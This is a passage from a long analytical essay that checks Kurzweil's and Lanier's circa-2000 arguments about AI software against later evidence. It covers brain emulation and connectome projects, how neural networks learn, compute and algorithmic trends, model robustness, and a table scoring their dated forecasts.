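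Kurzweil replied the same month that his critics were mistaking the details for the whole. He argued that researchers can reproduce what a pancreas does without simulating every structure inside every cell. They can study one insulin-producing cell, describe its function and apply that description to all the others, and engineers were already testing artificial pancreases designed this way. He said the brain likewise repeats the same designs many times, and that the genome is too small to specify a different one for every circuit. He was looking for biological methods that could speed up AI, and denied that he wanted to simulate a brain from the bottom up without understanding it.

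The pancreas example works because physiologists already knew that the cells sense glucose and release insulin, so an engineer can test whether a substitute does the same. For much of the brain, nobody can yet state the function that a simpler algorithm should reproduce. Repetition in the brain's structure reduces the work but doesn't solve that problem. Kurzweil had also stressed the brain's variety, writing in 2001 that it has hundreds of regions, each organised differently.

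An experiment published in 2017 by the neuroscientists Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording supports the view that data do not automatically bring understanding. They applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulated 1970s computer chip with about 3,500 transistors. They had its complete wiring diagram and could record every transistor while the chip ran video games such as *Donkey Kong*. When they disabled transistors one at a time, they found that some were needed for only one game. A researcher might have called those needed for *Donkey Kong* "Donkey Kong transistors", but they carried out basic operations that were not specific to that game. Most of the analyses revealed little about how the chip processed information. The methods might work better on a brain, but the researchers could check their results against the chip's known workings, which neuroscientists cannot do with a brain.

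The same chip supports a different objection to Allen and Greaves. Cannon (2011) argued in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand* that scanning lets people simulate systems they do not understand. Hobbyists had reconstructed this chip from microscope photographs, and their simulation ran the original games without any theory of how the games worked. The simulation succeeded because every transistor follows a simple rule that engineers already knew, whereas neurons follow many different rules that a scan of the wiring doesn't reveal.

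Allen and Greaves had anticipated this point with an analogy, writing that a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy would not be enough to simulate its flight, because one must also know how the parts work together. The large brain-simulation projects soon let researchers test how far they could get without that knowledge.

### The Blue Brain and Human Brain projects

The neuroscientist Henry Markram started the Blue Brain Project in Switzerland in 2005 to build detailed simulations of rodent brains, and eventually of a human one. At a conference in 2009 he said his team could build a human brain within ten years. In 2013 the European Union launched the Human Brain Project, which Markram helped lead. It had a planned budget of about €1 billion over a decade, and its best-known goal was to simulate a human brain.

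Blue Brain's main early result, published in 2015, was a simulation of about 31,000 neurons in a third of a cubic millimetre of rat cortex. The researchers had measured only a small fraction of the connections, so they used an algorithm to infer the rest from the neurons' shapes and how close their branches came to one another. Schons (2025) reports in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* that the project later modelled 4.2 million neurons, about 2 per cent of a rat's total by his figures. Blue Brain closed at the end of 2024 without simulating a whole mouse or human brain at this level of detail.

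In 2014, within a year of the Human Brain Project's launch, hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter criticising its narrow focus and management. After a review, Markram lost his leading role and the project concentrated on brain atlases, software and shared computing services. It ended in 2023 after spending about €600 million. Researchers still use many of its tools, but it did not produce a simulated human brain.

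Schons writes that several of Blue Brain's original goals "proved harder to reach than expected", but this understates how far the project fell short of its ten-year promise, having modelled only a few per cent of a rat brain. The failure counts only partly against Kurzweil. In *How to Create a Mind* (2012), he thought that Blue Brain's molecular detail would make it too slow and that human-level intelligence would need a more abstract model of what the brain computes. But the episode weakens his charge of "engineer's pessimism", because Markram was as immersed in the problem as anyone and badly overestimated how fast his field would move.

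### Wiring diagrams and working models

Researchers have made much more progress in mapping brains than in simulating them. A wiring diagram, or connectome, lists all the neurons in a nervous system and the connections between them. To make one, researchers preserve a brain, cut it into slices a few tens of nanometres thick, photograph each slice with an electron microscope and trace each neuron from slice to slice. Software does most of the tracing, and people correct its mistakes.

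The fullest recent assessment is *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025). The table combines its findings with those in Schons's guide, as of autumn 2025.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring diagram | Most notable models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 302 | Complete since 1986 | Virtual worms that crawl, with limited and often inaccurate behaviour |
| Larval zebrafish | About 100,000 | Whole brain imaged; tracing and checking under way | A model of responses to visual motion, which also controls a swimming robot |
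| Adult fruit fly | About 140,000 | Complete | A whole-brain model that predicts feeding and grooming circuits |
| Mouse | About 70 million | One cubic millimetre, about 0.2 per cent of the brain | A model of about 52,000 neurons in the visual cortex |
| Human | About 86 billion | One cubic millimetre, about a millionth of the brain | A human-scale test with simplified neurons, running 120 times slower than real time |

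The worm *C. elegans* is the clearest example of the gap between a wiring diagram and a working model. Researchers have had a diagram of its roughly 300 neurons for forty years, but nobody has used it to build a convincing digital worm. The diagram does not show how strong each connection is or how each cell responds to its inputs. It also leaves out the chemicals that spread between neurons and change how whole circuits behave. Recordings from living animals could supply some of this information, but researchers have recorded only about half of a worm's neurons at once.

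The fruit fly offers better support for Kurzweil. In October 2024 a large collaboration published the complete wiring diagram of an adult female's brain, with 139,255 neurons. Philip Shiu and colleagues used it to model more than 127,000 of them. Every neuron in the model was the same simple unit, which added up its inputs and fired when the total passed a threshold. The strength of each connection depended on the number of contacts in the diagram, and whether it excited or inhibited its target depended on the chemical the neuron probably released. Switching on the model's sugar-sensing neurons activated neurons that make a real fly extend its mouthparts to feed. Experiments on living flies confirmed many of the model's predictions.

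A wiring diagram can reveal a good deal about function even when the model ignores most of the biology. But the successes were in fairly direct paths from sensation to movement, and the model does not learn. It also did not give AI developers a new algorithm.

In 2016 IARPA, an agency that funds research for the US intelligence services, began a programme of about $100 million called MICrONS (Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks). It aimed to improve machine learning by reverse-engineering the brain's algorithms, which makes it the closest thing to a public test of Kurzweil's plan. Researchers recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons in the visual cortex of a mouse while it watched films, then mapped the wiring of the cubic millimetre of tissue containing them.

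The team published the results in April 2025. The volume contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million connections. Software detected the connections automatically, and people have checked the full tracing of only a small fraction of the neurons. One finding was that neurons that respond to similar features are more likely to connect to one another. In a related project, researchers trained an artificial neural network on recordings from several mice, and the network could predict how those mice's neurons would respond to new films. These results are important for neuroscience, but machine learning had advanced enormously by 2025 without them.

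Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish between a simulation, which only has to match a system's outputs, and an emulation, which must produce them by the same internal causes. By their standard, the network that predicts the activity of mouse neurons is a simulation. No existing model meets their minimum for an emulation, which includes a complete and verified wiring diagram, connections that grow and disappear, and interacting chemical signals. This test is stricter than Kurzweil's, since he wanted algorithms that do the same job as a brain region. A fairer measure would be the number of human brain regions with such an algorithm, but neuroscientists do not agree on a list of regions, let alone on which models are good enough to count.

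They also disagree about how much detail matters. *Advancing Research and Development for Whole Brain Emulation*, on the Carboncopies Foundation's website, summarises a 2026 study by Lin and colleagues in *Science*. A hibernation-like state removed about half the connections in a mouse's hippocampus, a region important for memory, yet the memories survived. If the result holds up, a model may not need every connection to preserve what an animal has learned. That would help Kurzweil's case for simplification, but it also implies that a full wiring diagram does not by itself show which connections store a memory.

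### How fast the data have grown

Kurzweil's forecast relied on yearly doubling in human brain scanning, or about a 1,000-fold improvement per decade. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) estimates that capabilities for acquiring brain data have grown roughly fivefold per decade since the 1980s, doubling about every 4.3 years. The comparison is inexact because the estimate draws heavily on animal experiments, while Kurzweil was describing scans of humans.

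Other measures have improved faster, though still well short of his rate. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the effective bandwidth of neural recordings, which combines the number of neurons recorded at once with how often each is sampled, has risen about 100-fold since 2008. That is a doubling about every two and a half years, whereas yearly doubling would have multiplied it by about 130,000. The cost of reconstructing a neuron fell from an estimated $16,500 for the original worm diagram to roughly $100 for recent zebrafish work, halving about every five years. Schons puts the cost for mice at more than $1,000 per neuron.

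AI may soon make these costs fall faster. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate that imaging a whole mouse brain would cost $200–300 million and that having people correct the tracing would cost another $7–21 billion. Zanichelli and colleagues report that newer tracing software makes far fewer errors, which has cut the cost of correction to about that of imaging. Recording living brains is harder to speed up, because light scatters in tissue and electrodes damage it. Schons thinks recording every neuron in a mouse brain may not be possible until late this century, if ever.

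Detailed models of every human brain region now seem very unlikely to exist by 2031, the date Kurzweil gave. The 2025 assessment, whose authors want more funding for the field and so have reason to be optimistic, suggests that models of animals with fewer than a million neurons could arrive within the decade, and that a large project to emulate the human brain might begin in about ten years or more.

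### What today's AI took from neuroscience

Modern AI did borrow from the brain, but mostly long before Kurzweil announced his plan. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described the neuron as a simple unit that fires when enough of its inputs are active. Artificial neural networks still consist of loosely similar units. From 1959 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found cells in the visual cortex of cats that respond to edges at particular angles, and others that respond to the same edge across a wider area. Kunihiko Fukushima copied this arrangement in a layered network in 1980, and Yann LeCun and colleagues trained a related design to read handwritten digits in 1989. Networks descended from the 1989 design transformed image recognition in 2012.

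This is a success for the idea of taking methods from the brain. But Hubel and Wiesel recorded one cell at a time with an electrode, so it did not depend on better scanning. Engineers also took one general principle about one part of the brain and developed it in their own way.

Backpropagation, the method that trains these networks, has a weaker connection to biology. It compares a network's output with the desired one, then works backwards to calculate how each connection should change to reduce the error. Neuroscientists have proposed several ways the brain might do something similar, but nobody has shown that brains learn this way. The transformer, the design behind most language models, came from research on machine translation in 2017. Its inventors wanted a network that could process all the words of a sentence in parallel, which suits modern chips, and they were not modelling any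 brain region.

A typical language model also does not resemble the system Kurzweil described. He wrote in 2001 that the brain "is not one big neural net", and he expected engineers to reproduce the variety of its regions. A transformer repeats nearly the same layer dozens of times and acquires most of its specialised abilities in training. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* calls modern AI designs "fundamentally different from brains" and compares AI to glass that imitates the sparkle of a diamond. The paper argues for brain emulation, which is a motive for stressing the difference, but it is right about the internal mechanisms.

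Hearing, Kurzweil's main example, followed the same course. He told Allen that insights into how the brain transforms sound had greatly accelerated his own work on speech recognition. A little of that influence remains in OpenAI's Whisper, which starts by dividing sound into frequency bands spaced roughly as people perceive pitch, a scale that psychologists proposed in 1937. A trained network does the rest without a model of the brain's auditory regions. Researchers have also trained networks to separate overlapping voices, the ability that had impressed Kurzweil in Watts's model.

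In some cases engineers found methods that worked before neuroscientists used them to interpret the brain, the opposite of the order Kurzweil had expected. Daniel Yamins, James DiCarlo and colleagues reported in 2014 that artificial neural networks trained only to recognise objects predicted the responses of neurons in a monkey's visual cortex better than earlier models did. In the 1990s neuroscientists explained the activity of dopamine, a chemical that neurons use to signal, with a learning rule that computer scientists had already developed, partly from psychological research on how animals learn.

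Kurzweil wrote in 2001 that he was not saying reverse-engineering was "the only route" to human-level AI, only that it was a critical source of knowledge to combine with other methods. The success of AI that owes little to brain scans therefore does not contradict him. But he also offered reverse-engineering as his specific answer to Lanier's question of where the software would come from, and used it to justify a date. If the software comes from somewhere else, progress in brain research is little help in predicting when it will arrive. To claim that he identified the source in advance, Kurzweil has to rely on another part of his reply, his case for self-organising methods.

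## Learning systems as a way around hand-written software

Kurzweil's case for self-organising methods takes up only a few paragraphs of his reply, but it describes the AI of the 2020s better than his plan for the brain does. Lanier had argued that software gets more brittle as it grows. Kurzweil answered that neural networks, Markov models and genetic algorithms could make a system more complex without the brittleness of explicit logic. A person designs the learning process, and data or selection then produces most of the behaviour. Kurzweil wrote that such systems often behave in subtle ways that their designers could not predict.

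Kurzweil contrasted self-organising methods with Cyc, a project begun in 1984 to give a computer common sense by entering facts and rules by hand. He did not expect anyone to program human intelligence "link by link" in that way, but he also warned that self-organising methods were not an easy short cut.

He claimed that a short hand-written program can produce very complicated behaviour if it learns, and that the result will be less brittle than ordinary software. The first claim could be true even if the second is false.

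### The genome argument

Kurzweil's evidence for the first claim was the human genome. It contains about 800 million bytes, but much of it is repetition, with one sequence occurring hundreds of thousands of times. He estimated that without the repetition, 23 million bytes of useful information remain, which is less than Microsoft Word takes up. He thought that describing the brain's roughly 100 trillion connections would take a million times as much information as the genome holds, so the genome cannot list them. In his account, it specifies processes that start with a lot of random wiring, which then organises itself as the person encounters the world.

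Kurzweil's arithmetic is sound, and it supports his argument more strongly than he claimed. Identifying which of about 100 billion neurons a connection leads to takes about 37 bits, or nearly five bytes, so a list of 100 trillion connections would fill about 460 trillion bytes. That is about 600,000 times the size of the full genome, close to Kurzweil's figure, but about 20 million times his 23 million useful bytes.

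In 2010, after Kurzweil had repeated the argument in a talk, the biologist PZ Myers objected that a genome does nothing without a cell to read it. Genes specify proteins, he pointed out, and a brain develops only as those proteins interact with one another, with cells and with their surroundings. Kurzweil replied that he was using the genome to estimate how complicated the brain's design is, not proposing to build a brain from it.

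Information theory makes the objection more precise. The length of the shortest description of something depends on the machine that reads it, and switching machines can add as much as the length of a program that makes the new machine imitate the old one. Here the old machine is a fertilised egg, with all its chemistry, and nobody knows how long a program that imitated it would be. In Kurzweil's defence, much the same machinery builds livers and mice, so little of it can be specific to human intelligence. His figure is therefore a reasonable guide to how much of the design is specific to the brain, though a poor one to how much work it would take to replace the brain with software.

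A short design can still be very hard to find, just as a ten-character password can be hard to guess. Evolution took hundreds of millions of years to arrive at Kurzweil's 23 million bytes. Lanier doubted that anyone knew how to write the software for human-level AI, and the genome argument is a good reply only if the software's length is what makes it hard to write.

Kurzweil also credited the environment with part of the brain's development. A machine that learns needs a substitute for childhood experience, and language models use text. Meta trained Llama 3, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), or very roughly 60 trillion bytes. That is more than two million times the amount of useful information Kurzweil estimated was in the genome.

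### How training works

A very small language model can show the method. According to Julio in *Demystifying AI*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published a program of about 200 lines on 12 February 2026 that trains a network and then uses it to generate text. It needs only Python and three of its standard modules. Karpathy says in *microgpt* that the file contains the whole algorithm and that "everything else is just efficiency".

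Microgpt learns to make up names from a list of 32,000 real ones. It repeats these steps:

1. The program takes a name and splits it into letters. With a marker for where a name begins or ends, there are 27 possible symbols.
2. At each position, the network gives every symbol a probability of coming next. It calculates these from the letters so far and from its parameters, which are adjustable numbers that start out random.
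3. The program calculates the error, or loss. If the network gave the correct symbol a probability *p*, the loss is −ln *p*, which is small when *p* is close to 1.
4. Backpropagation works out how the loss would change if each parameter rose slightly.
5. The program moves every parameter a little in the direction that reduces the loss.

In its simplest form, the last step changes a parameter *w* to

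*w* − *η* × (slope of the loss with respect to *w*)

where *η* is a small number called the learning rate. Suppose that raising a parameter by 0.01 would raise the loss by 0.003. The slope is 0.3, and with a learning rate of 0.1 the program lowers the parameter by 0.03. Microgpt uses a refinement of this rule that also takes earlier slopes into account.

A network that guesses evenly among 27 symbols has a loss of ln 27, or about 3.3. The Daily Compress' *microgpt* (2026) reports that the loss starts there and falls to about 2.37 after 1,000 steps of one name each. The network is then about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 11 equally likely symbols (*e*^2.37). The programmer chose the shape of the network, the measure of error and the examples, but wrote no spelling rules, such as that *u* usually follows *q*. The network picked up spelling habits from the names.

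Large language models begin the same way, but with far more text. Their developers then train them on examples of good answers and on tasks whose results another program can check, such as programming.

### Why Lanier's verdict on evolved software does not carry over

Lanier's doubts about software that improves itself were mostly about a different method, the genetic algorithm, which makes random variants of a program, keeps the best and repeats. He enjoyed taking part in this research, but its record had disappointed him. He wrote that he loved Darwin but would not count on him "to write code". He argued that evolution is brilliant at optimising and stupid at strategising, since it produced excellent fins and paws but never the wheel. Kurzweil answered that some proteins contain small wheel-like structures, and that evolution produced humans, who make wheels.

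Lanier's verdict was fair in 2000 as a judgement on blind evolution and has held up reasonably well, but it does not apply to backpropagation. A random change shows only whether that one change helped. Microgpt has 4,192 parameters, and testing them one at a time would take 4,192 extra runs of the network, whereas backpropagation finds all the slopes with about as much computation as a few runs. For a network with billions of parameters, testing each one separately would be infeasible.

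Evolutionary methods have also become more useful since trained networks began proposing the changes. In May 2025 Google DeepMind described AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models suggest changes to a program and automatic tests select the best versions. According to Google's own figures, one result recovers an average of 0.7 per cent of its worldwide computing resources, and another made a basic operation in the training of its Gemini models 23 per cent faster, which shortened the training by 1 per cent. The method works only where a program can score the results, but these are the kind of improvements to working software that Lanier had looked for and not found.

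### Layers that change fast

Lanier's objection to neural networks was more general and rested on his rule that layers which change fast never change very much. Besides germs and owls, he cited the Java applet, a small program that runs inside a web page. Anyone could write one quickly, but it would look much like every other quickly written applet.

Over weeks or months of training, the parameters of a modern AI system (its fast layer) go from random numbers to values that let it translate, write programs and discuss contract law, while the code beneath them (its slow layer) hardly changes. This is an important counterexample to Lanier's rule, which he based on "every example we know".

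The comparison with applets fails because an applet does only what its author wrote, while a network's parameters can represent an enormous range of behaviour. The mathematician George Cybenko proved in 1989 that even a simple network, if large enough, can approximate any continuous relation between inputs and outputs to any desired accuracy. Lanier could have known this in 2000. But the theorem establishes only that suitable parameters exist, not that training will find them, so it did not settle the matter at the time.

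Lanier also doubted that a neural network would grow until it could rewrite its own operating system. Something close to that has since happened, when AI agents translated Bun, a software layer that Anthropic's own programming tool runs on, into Rust. An engineer planned the work and an existing set of tests checked it, whereas in the scenario Lanier mocked, the network did it through a moment of insight brought on by its size.

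A milder version of Lanier's rule does hold for language models, in that deep changes take longer than shallow ones. A model can adapt to new instructions within seconds, but its parameters normally stay fixed while people use it, so the change disappears when the conversation ends. Giving it a substantially new skill usually takes weeks or months of further training, which is still far less time than evolution would need to turn germs into owls.

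### Code, parameters and the software underneath

Microgpt has about 21 parameters for every line of code, but the ratio matters less than what happens as the network grows. Let *n* be the width of the network, meaning how many numbers it uses to represent each symbol. The number of parameters is then

12*n*² + 70*n*

The first term comes from the layer that does most of the calculation, and the second from tables for the 27 symbols and 16 positions. Karpathy set *n* to 16, which gives 4,192 parameters. Setting it to 1,000 gives about 12 million, and the program is still 200 lines long because only one number has changed. The larger version would be too slow to be useful, but Kurzweil's first claim was about complexity, and he was right about that. Julio puts the largest models in use at hundreds of billions of parameters.

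Making a learning system fast is what takes a lot of code. *nanochat* (Willison, 2025) describes a larger program by Karpathy, around 8,000 lines long, that trains a complete chatbot and gives it a web page to run on. Four hours of training on a rented computer with eight AI chips, at about $24 an hour, produce a model that can hold a conversation.

Nanochat relies on PyTorch, a library that carries out neural-network calculations efficiently. PyTorch has about 1.87 million lines of code, excluding code from other projects, based on the software company Factory's approximate counts for each programming language. PyTorch usually runs on Linux. OSTechNix ran several counting tools on a test version of Linux 7.2 and found 30 to 32 million lines of code, or 40 to 43 million with comments and blank lines.

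By these counts, nanochat is about one line in 4,000 of the software it needs. This ratio exaggerates its dependence on old code, because any one computer uses only a small part of Linux. Teo (2026), in *The Linux Kernel Tree About To Hit 40 Million Lines*, passed on to the kernel's mailing list a headline that puts AMD's driver alone at more than 6 million lines, and a machine with Nvidia chips does not need that driver.

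Learning systems have therefore not replaced hand-written software, and the software and hardware they run on still fail. Meta's engineers reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training the largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, or about one every three hours. Most came from confirmed or suspected hardware faults. Because the chips worked in step, a single failure could stop the whole run, an example of a system that breaks before it bends. But the engineers had automated most of the restarts and reported that useful training took up more than 90 per cent of the time. The failures made training slower and more expensive but did not limit what the network could learn.

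### Whether AI tracked Moore's law

The computing used to train AI systems roughly kept pace with Moore's law until around 2010. Jaime Sevilla and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, found that it doubled about every 20 months up to then, close to Lanier's figure of a year and a half for hardware, and roughly every six months afterward. Epoch AI, a research institute that Sevilla directs, estimates that training compute for the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

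Chips have not improved nearly as fast. Epoch AI estimates that the computing a dollar buys on AI chips has risen about 30 per cent a year. Methods have also improved. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that between 2012 and 2023 the training compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months.

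The table shows what each rate would amount to over ten years if it continued.

| Quantity | Growth in one year | Growth in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Computing per dollar on AI chips (Epoch AI) | 1.3 times | 14 times |
| Moore's law at Lanier's rate | 1.6 times | 100 times |
| Price-performance at Kurzweil's rate | 2 times | 1,000 times |
| Algorithmic efficiency (Ho and colleagues) | 2.8 times | 33,000 times |
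| Training compute (Epoch AI) | 5 times | 10 million times |

If training compute grows fivefold a year and computing per dollar grows only 1.3-fold, the remaining factor of about 3.8 must come from elsewhere. Most of it comes from spending more money on chips and longer runs. Some comes from getting more out of each chip, for instance by calculating with less precise numbers. Ben Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI found in 2024 that the cost of the most expensive training runs had grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016. That leaves a fair amount of the growth to better use of the chips, though the periods and samples behind these figures differ.

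Better methods multiply the effect of this computing, so the two together grow about 14-fold a year (5 × 2.8). Because the factors multiply, their shares are calculated from logarithms: cheaper chips account for about 10 per cent of the growth, better methods for 40 per cent, and spending and better use of the chips for the other 50 per cent. Moore's law, which Lanier and Kurzweil both used to mean more computing for the same money, is the smallest of the three contributions.

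The contributions of better methods and more computing are harder to separate than these figures suggest. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce the gain in efficiency from 2012 to 2023, which the earlier estimate puts at 22,000-fold. They retrained small models with individual improvements removed, and could account for less than a factor of ten. Including other improvements from published research brought the total to less than 100. Much of the rest came from replacing the LSTM, an older kind of network, with the transformer, whose advantage is small in small models and grows with the amount of computing. The best new idea of the period was therefore worth so much only because developers were willing to pay for enormous training runs.

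Spending on training runs cannot keep growing at this rate. If the cost of a run rose 3.8-fold every year, a run that costs $1 billion now would cost about $800 billion in five years. Anyone who extrapolates the trend in training compute is forecasting how much companies will spend, which charts of chip performance do not show.

### Whether brittleness went away

Language models easily handle many of the small errors that stop an ordinary program. A model asked to add up a list and give the "totel" will give the total. It will also usually recognize 25/05/2003 as a date in May, which the receiving program in the earlier date-format example could not do. Kurzweil's second claim is right about mistakes like these.

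The evidence on damage to parameters is more mixed. Developers routinely round a trained model's parameters to a few bits each, which slightly changes almost all of them, and the model still works nearly as well. But in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Mengxia Yu and colleagues (2024) found that deleting a single parameter, out of several billion, left some models unable to produce sensible text. Deleting thousands of other unusually large parameters did much less harm. A random fault will almost certainly miss the critical parameter, so these models are extremely robust by the earlier test of how often small changes do serious damage, although one particular small change can still disable them.

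Inputs have similar weak points. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that changes to an image too small for a person to see could make a network misidentify the object in it. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues later explained how this could happen. An image may contain 150,000 numbers, and tiny changes to each add up to a large change in the output if they all push it toward the wrong answer. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out.

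Language models can also fail without an attacker who calculates every change. In *The Medium is the Message*, Abinitha Gourabathina and colleagues at MIT (2025) altered patients' messages in ways that should not affect treatment, such as adding typing errors, extra spaces or more emotional wording. The four models they tested became about 7 to 9 per cent more likely to advise patients to look after themselves at home. In *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, Meghana Rajeev and colleagues (2025) added irrelevant sentences to mathematics problems. One sentence, which said that cats sleep for most of their lives, could more than double the chance of a wrong answer, though from a low starting level. Developers have since replaced the models in both studies, so the exact rates are out of date.

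These failures are harder to notice than a crash. Python stops with an error message when a program contains a misspelled name, but a model that gives a patient bad advice because of an extra space still answers fluently, and neither the patient nor the developer has any reason to suspect the space.

The research organisation METR has measured how AI models' reliability falls as tasks get longer. It times skilled people on a set of mostly programming tasks, has models try the same tasks, and fits a curve to the results. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that it completes half the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, this was about an hour, but the 80 per cent horizon was 15 minutes. For Claude Opus 4.5, released that November, METR first estimated a 50 per cent horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, almost five times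 as long, and an 80 per cent horizon of 27 minutes, not quite twice as long. METR has since revised its tests, and newer models have much longer horizons.

METR's curve gives the chance of success on a task of length *t* as

1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

where *h* is the 50 per cent horizon and *b* sets how steeply success falls. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet *b* is about 1, so the horizon for 99 per cent reliability would be *h*/99, or some 36 seconds. METR's tasks cannot confirm a figure so far from the middle of the curve, but it gives an idea of how much longer a developer may have to wait for a dependable system than for an impressive one.

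Lanier used "bending" to mean a gradual decline, and these models do bend on average. But the curve averages over many tasks, and any single attempt can still fail completely. He disliked that software required perfection "in a universe that prefers statistics". Trained models are statistical, which makes them much better at handling a messy world but less suitable for jobs where a nearly correct result is useless.

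### What Lanier has said about large models

Lanier's opinion of ordinary software did not soften much in the two decades after the manifesto. On the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2021, he called software "terrible stuff" and a slave of its own history. He was more hopeful about large language models. In "There Is No A.I.", an April 2023 essay for The New Yorker, he wrote that digital things had always had a brittle quality that made people conform to them, and that AI might end this if people used it well.

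Lanier repeated the point that year to Florence Read of the website UnHerd. He said he loved the idea of "computers just getting more flexible", and imagined asking a computer to rearrange itself for someone who is colour-blind. This is very close to what Kurzweil had told him in 2001, and close to Lanier's own 2003 proposal for modules that would read one another's screens. Some AI agents now operate other programs this way, by looking at an image of the screen and clicking buttons.

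Lanier has not accepted that the models are intelligent. He wrote in the magazine Tablet (2023) that there is no AI, only a new kind of social collaboration in which programs mash up what people have written. He told Read that when a chatbot behaves strangely, it is imitating something like a soap opera or fan fiction. In 2000 he had asked who would write the software for AI. Much of the answer is that millions of people did so unknowingly, because the models' complexity came from the books, web pages and computer code they wrote.

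Lanier went further with Read and said that the models contain no representation of ideas. That is difficult to reconcile with later research. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic found a pattern of activity inside one of its models that appeared in response to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it. When they strengthened the pattern, the model kept steering conversations towards the bridge. Such a specific pattern is a good deal more than a table of word statistics, though Lanier could reply that it is not meaning in the full sense.

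In April 2026, Lanier told an audience that he was "kind of down with" the technology itself but objected to the culture and economics around it, according to Brown University's *In visit to Brown, Jaron Lanier says people are thinking about AI* (2026). He was also surprised that something as simple as statistics on the order and distance of words could produce such results, and thought scientists should be asking what this reveals about language.

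### Whether deep learning was unforeseen

Lanier's surprise matters because his essay allowed that unforeseen intellectual achievements might let Moore's law outrun the problems of software. If deep learning was such an achievement, its success does not refute his argument.

There is a good case that it was. The transformer dates from 2017, and hardly anyone in 2000 expected a network trained to predict the next word to learn to write programs. Kurzweil didn't predict this, and he expected engineers to combine models of several hundred brain regions. The new methods also made a large difference. A 22,000-fold gain in efficiency is equivalent to 14.4 doublings of computing power. Without it, the results of 2023 would have taken another 14 years at Kurzweil's rate of hardware improvement and nearly 22 at Lanier's. These figures are rough because the gain depends heavily on scale, but they are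 too large to dismiss.

But most of the basic ideas behind learning systems were old. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made backpropagation widely known in 1986, and the LSTM dates from 1997. Kurzweil put neural networks first in his list of self-organising methods. Moravec predicted in 1998 that AI would improve as researchers got faster machines. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued that over the previous 70 years, general methods that use a lot of computing had kept beating methods built on human knowledge of a subject. Lanier can hardly call this approach unforeseen, since he considered ever larger neural networks in his own essay and rejected them.

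The proviso fits the transformer much better than it fits deep learning as a whole. Lanier was right that faster chips would not be enough, and the figures for spending and methods support this. He was wrong about where the new ideas would have to come from, because they improved a method he had dismissed with an analogy about germs and owls. Kurzweil picked the right family of methods, but he also named two others and put most of his hopes in brain research. Nothing in his list or in any chart of computing power indicated that the transformer would appear in 2017.

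## How the dated forecasts fared

Lanier and Kurzweil also made forecasts that people can check. The table takes them from Lanier's essay and Kurzweil's reply.

| Forecast | Due | Test | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil: $1,000 buys hardware able "to emulate the human brain" | 2020 | His own figure for the brain, 20,000 trillion calculations per second | Missed by a factor of more than 100 |
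| Kurzweil: flat chips near their limits and computing moves into three dimensions | 2011–2016 | Whether chips have many working layers | Right for memory, mostly wrong for processors |
| Kurzweil: software for human-level intelligence | Around 2030 | A long, strict Turing test | Open |
| Kurzweil: "detailed models" of several hundred brain regions | 2031 | A working model of each region | Very unlikely |
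| Kurzweil: non-biological intelligence dominates | "perhaps 2040 or 2050" | None agreed | Not due |
| Lanier: a cheap consumer computer a million times faster | About 2030 | Speed compared with a laptop of 2000 | Within reach for some calculations, far off for most programs |
| Lanier: maintaining computers occupies "almost every living person" | 2020–2030 | Share of workers in computing jobs | Wrong |
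| Lanier: people carry biological data between incompatible programs | No date | Whether software does it unaided | Partly right |
| Lanier: a program wins the Loebner Prize | "the coming years" | Award of the silver or gold medal | Wrong |
| Lanier: no "virtuoso engineers" among computers if software progresses as before | 2050 | Whether computers do such work | Not due, but doubtful |

### Brain hardware for $1,000

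In his 1999 book, Kurzweil estimated that the brain performs 20,000 trillion (2 × 10^16) calculations per second. He multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each, and by 200 calculations per second for each connection. Moravec's estimate, based on the retina, was 200 times lower.

Later estimates have not settled the matter. In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated that simulating a brain with simple spiking neurons would take about 10^18 operations per second, and that including the electrical behaviour of each neuron's branches would take 10^22. In 2020 Joe Carlsmith of the foundation Open Philanthropy asked how much computing would match the brain's abilities by any method. He thought 10^15 operations per second was more likely than not to be enough. Carlsmith's question is closer to Kurzweil's, because Kurzweil wanted to replace brain regions with simpler algorithms.

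Nvidia's RTX 3080, a graphics card released in September 2020 at $699, could do about 30 trillion operations per second in standard 32-bit arithmetic, or 119 trillion in the less precise 16-bit arithmetic that neural networks often use. That is 43 or 170 trillion per $1,000, and Kurzweil's figure is about 470 or 120 times higher. Kurzweil's book used 1999 dollars, and adjusting for inflation would cut the gap by about a third, but the $699 doesn't include the rest of the computer needed to run the card.

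A blog post, *kurzweils bad predictions about 2019* (2019), was harsher. It compared Kurzweil's figure with an Apple iMac Pro that cost more than $10,000 and could do 11 trillion operations per second, about 1/1,800 of his figure. The iMac was a poor choice because a $699 graphics card could do as much in 2019.

Whether $1,000 bought enough computing to match the brain in 2020 depends heavily on which estimate of the brain's computing power one accepts. By Moravec's estimate it did, at least in 16-bit arithmetic. By Carlsmith's it bought about a sixth of what was needed, and by Sandberg and Bostrom's estimate for spiking neurons, less than a five-thousandth. Memory fell even further short, because storing one byte for each of the brain's 100 trillion connections takes 100 terabytes and the RTX 3080 held 10 gigabytes.

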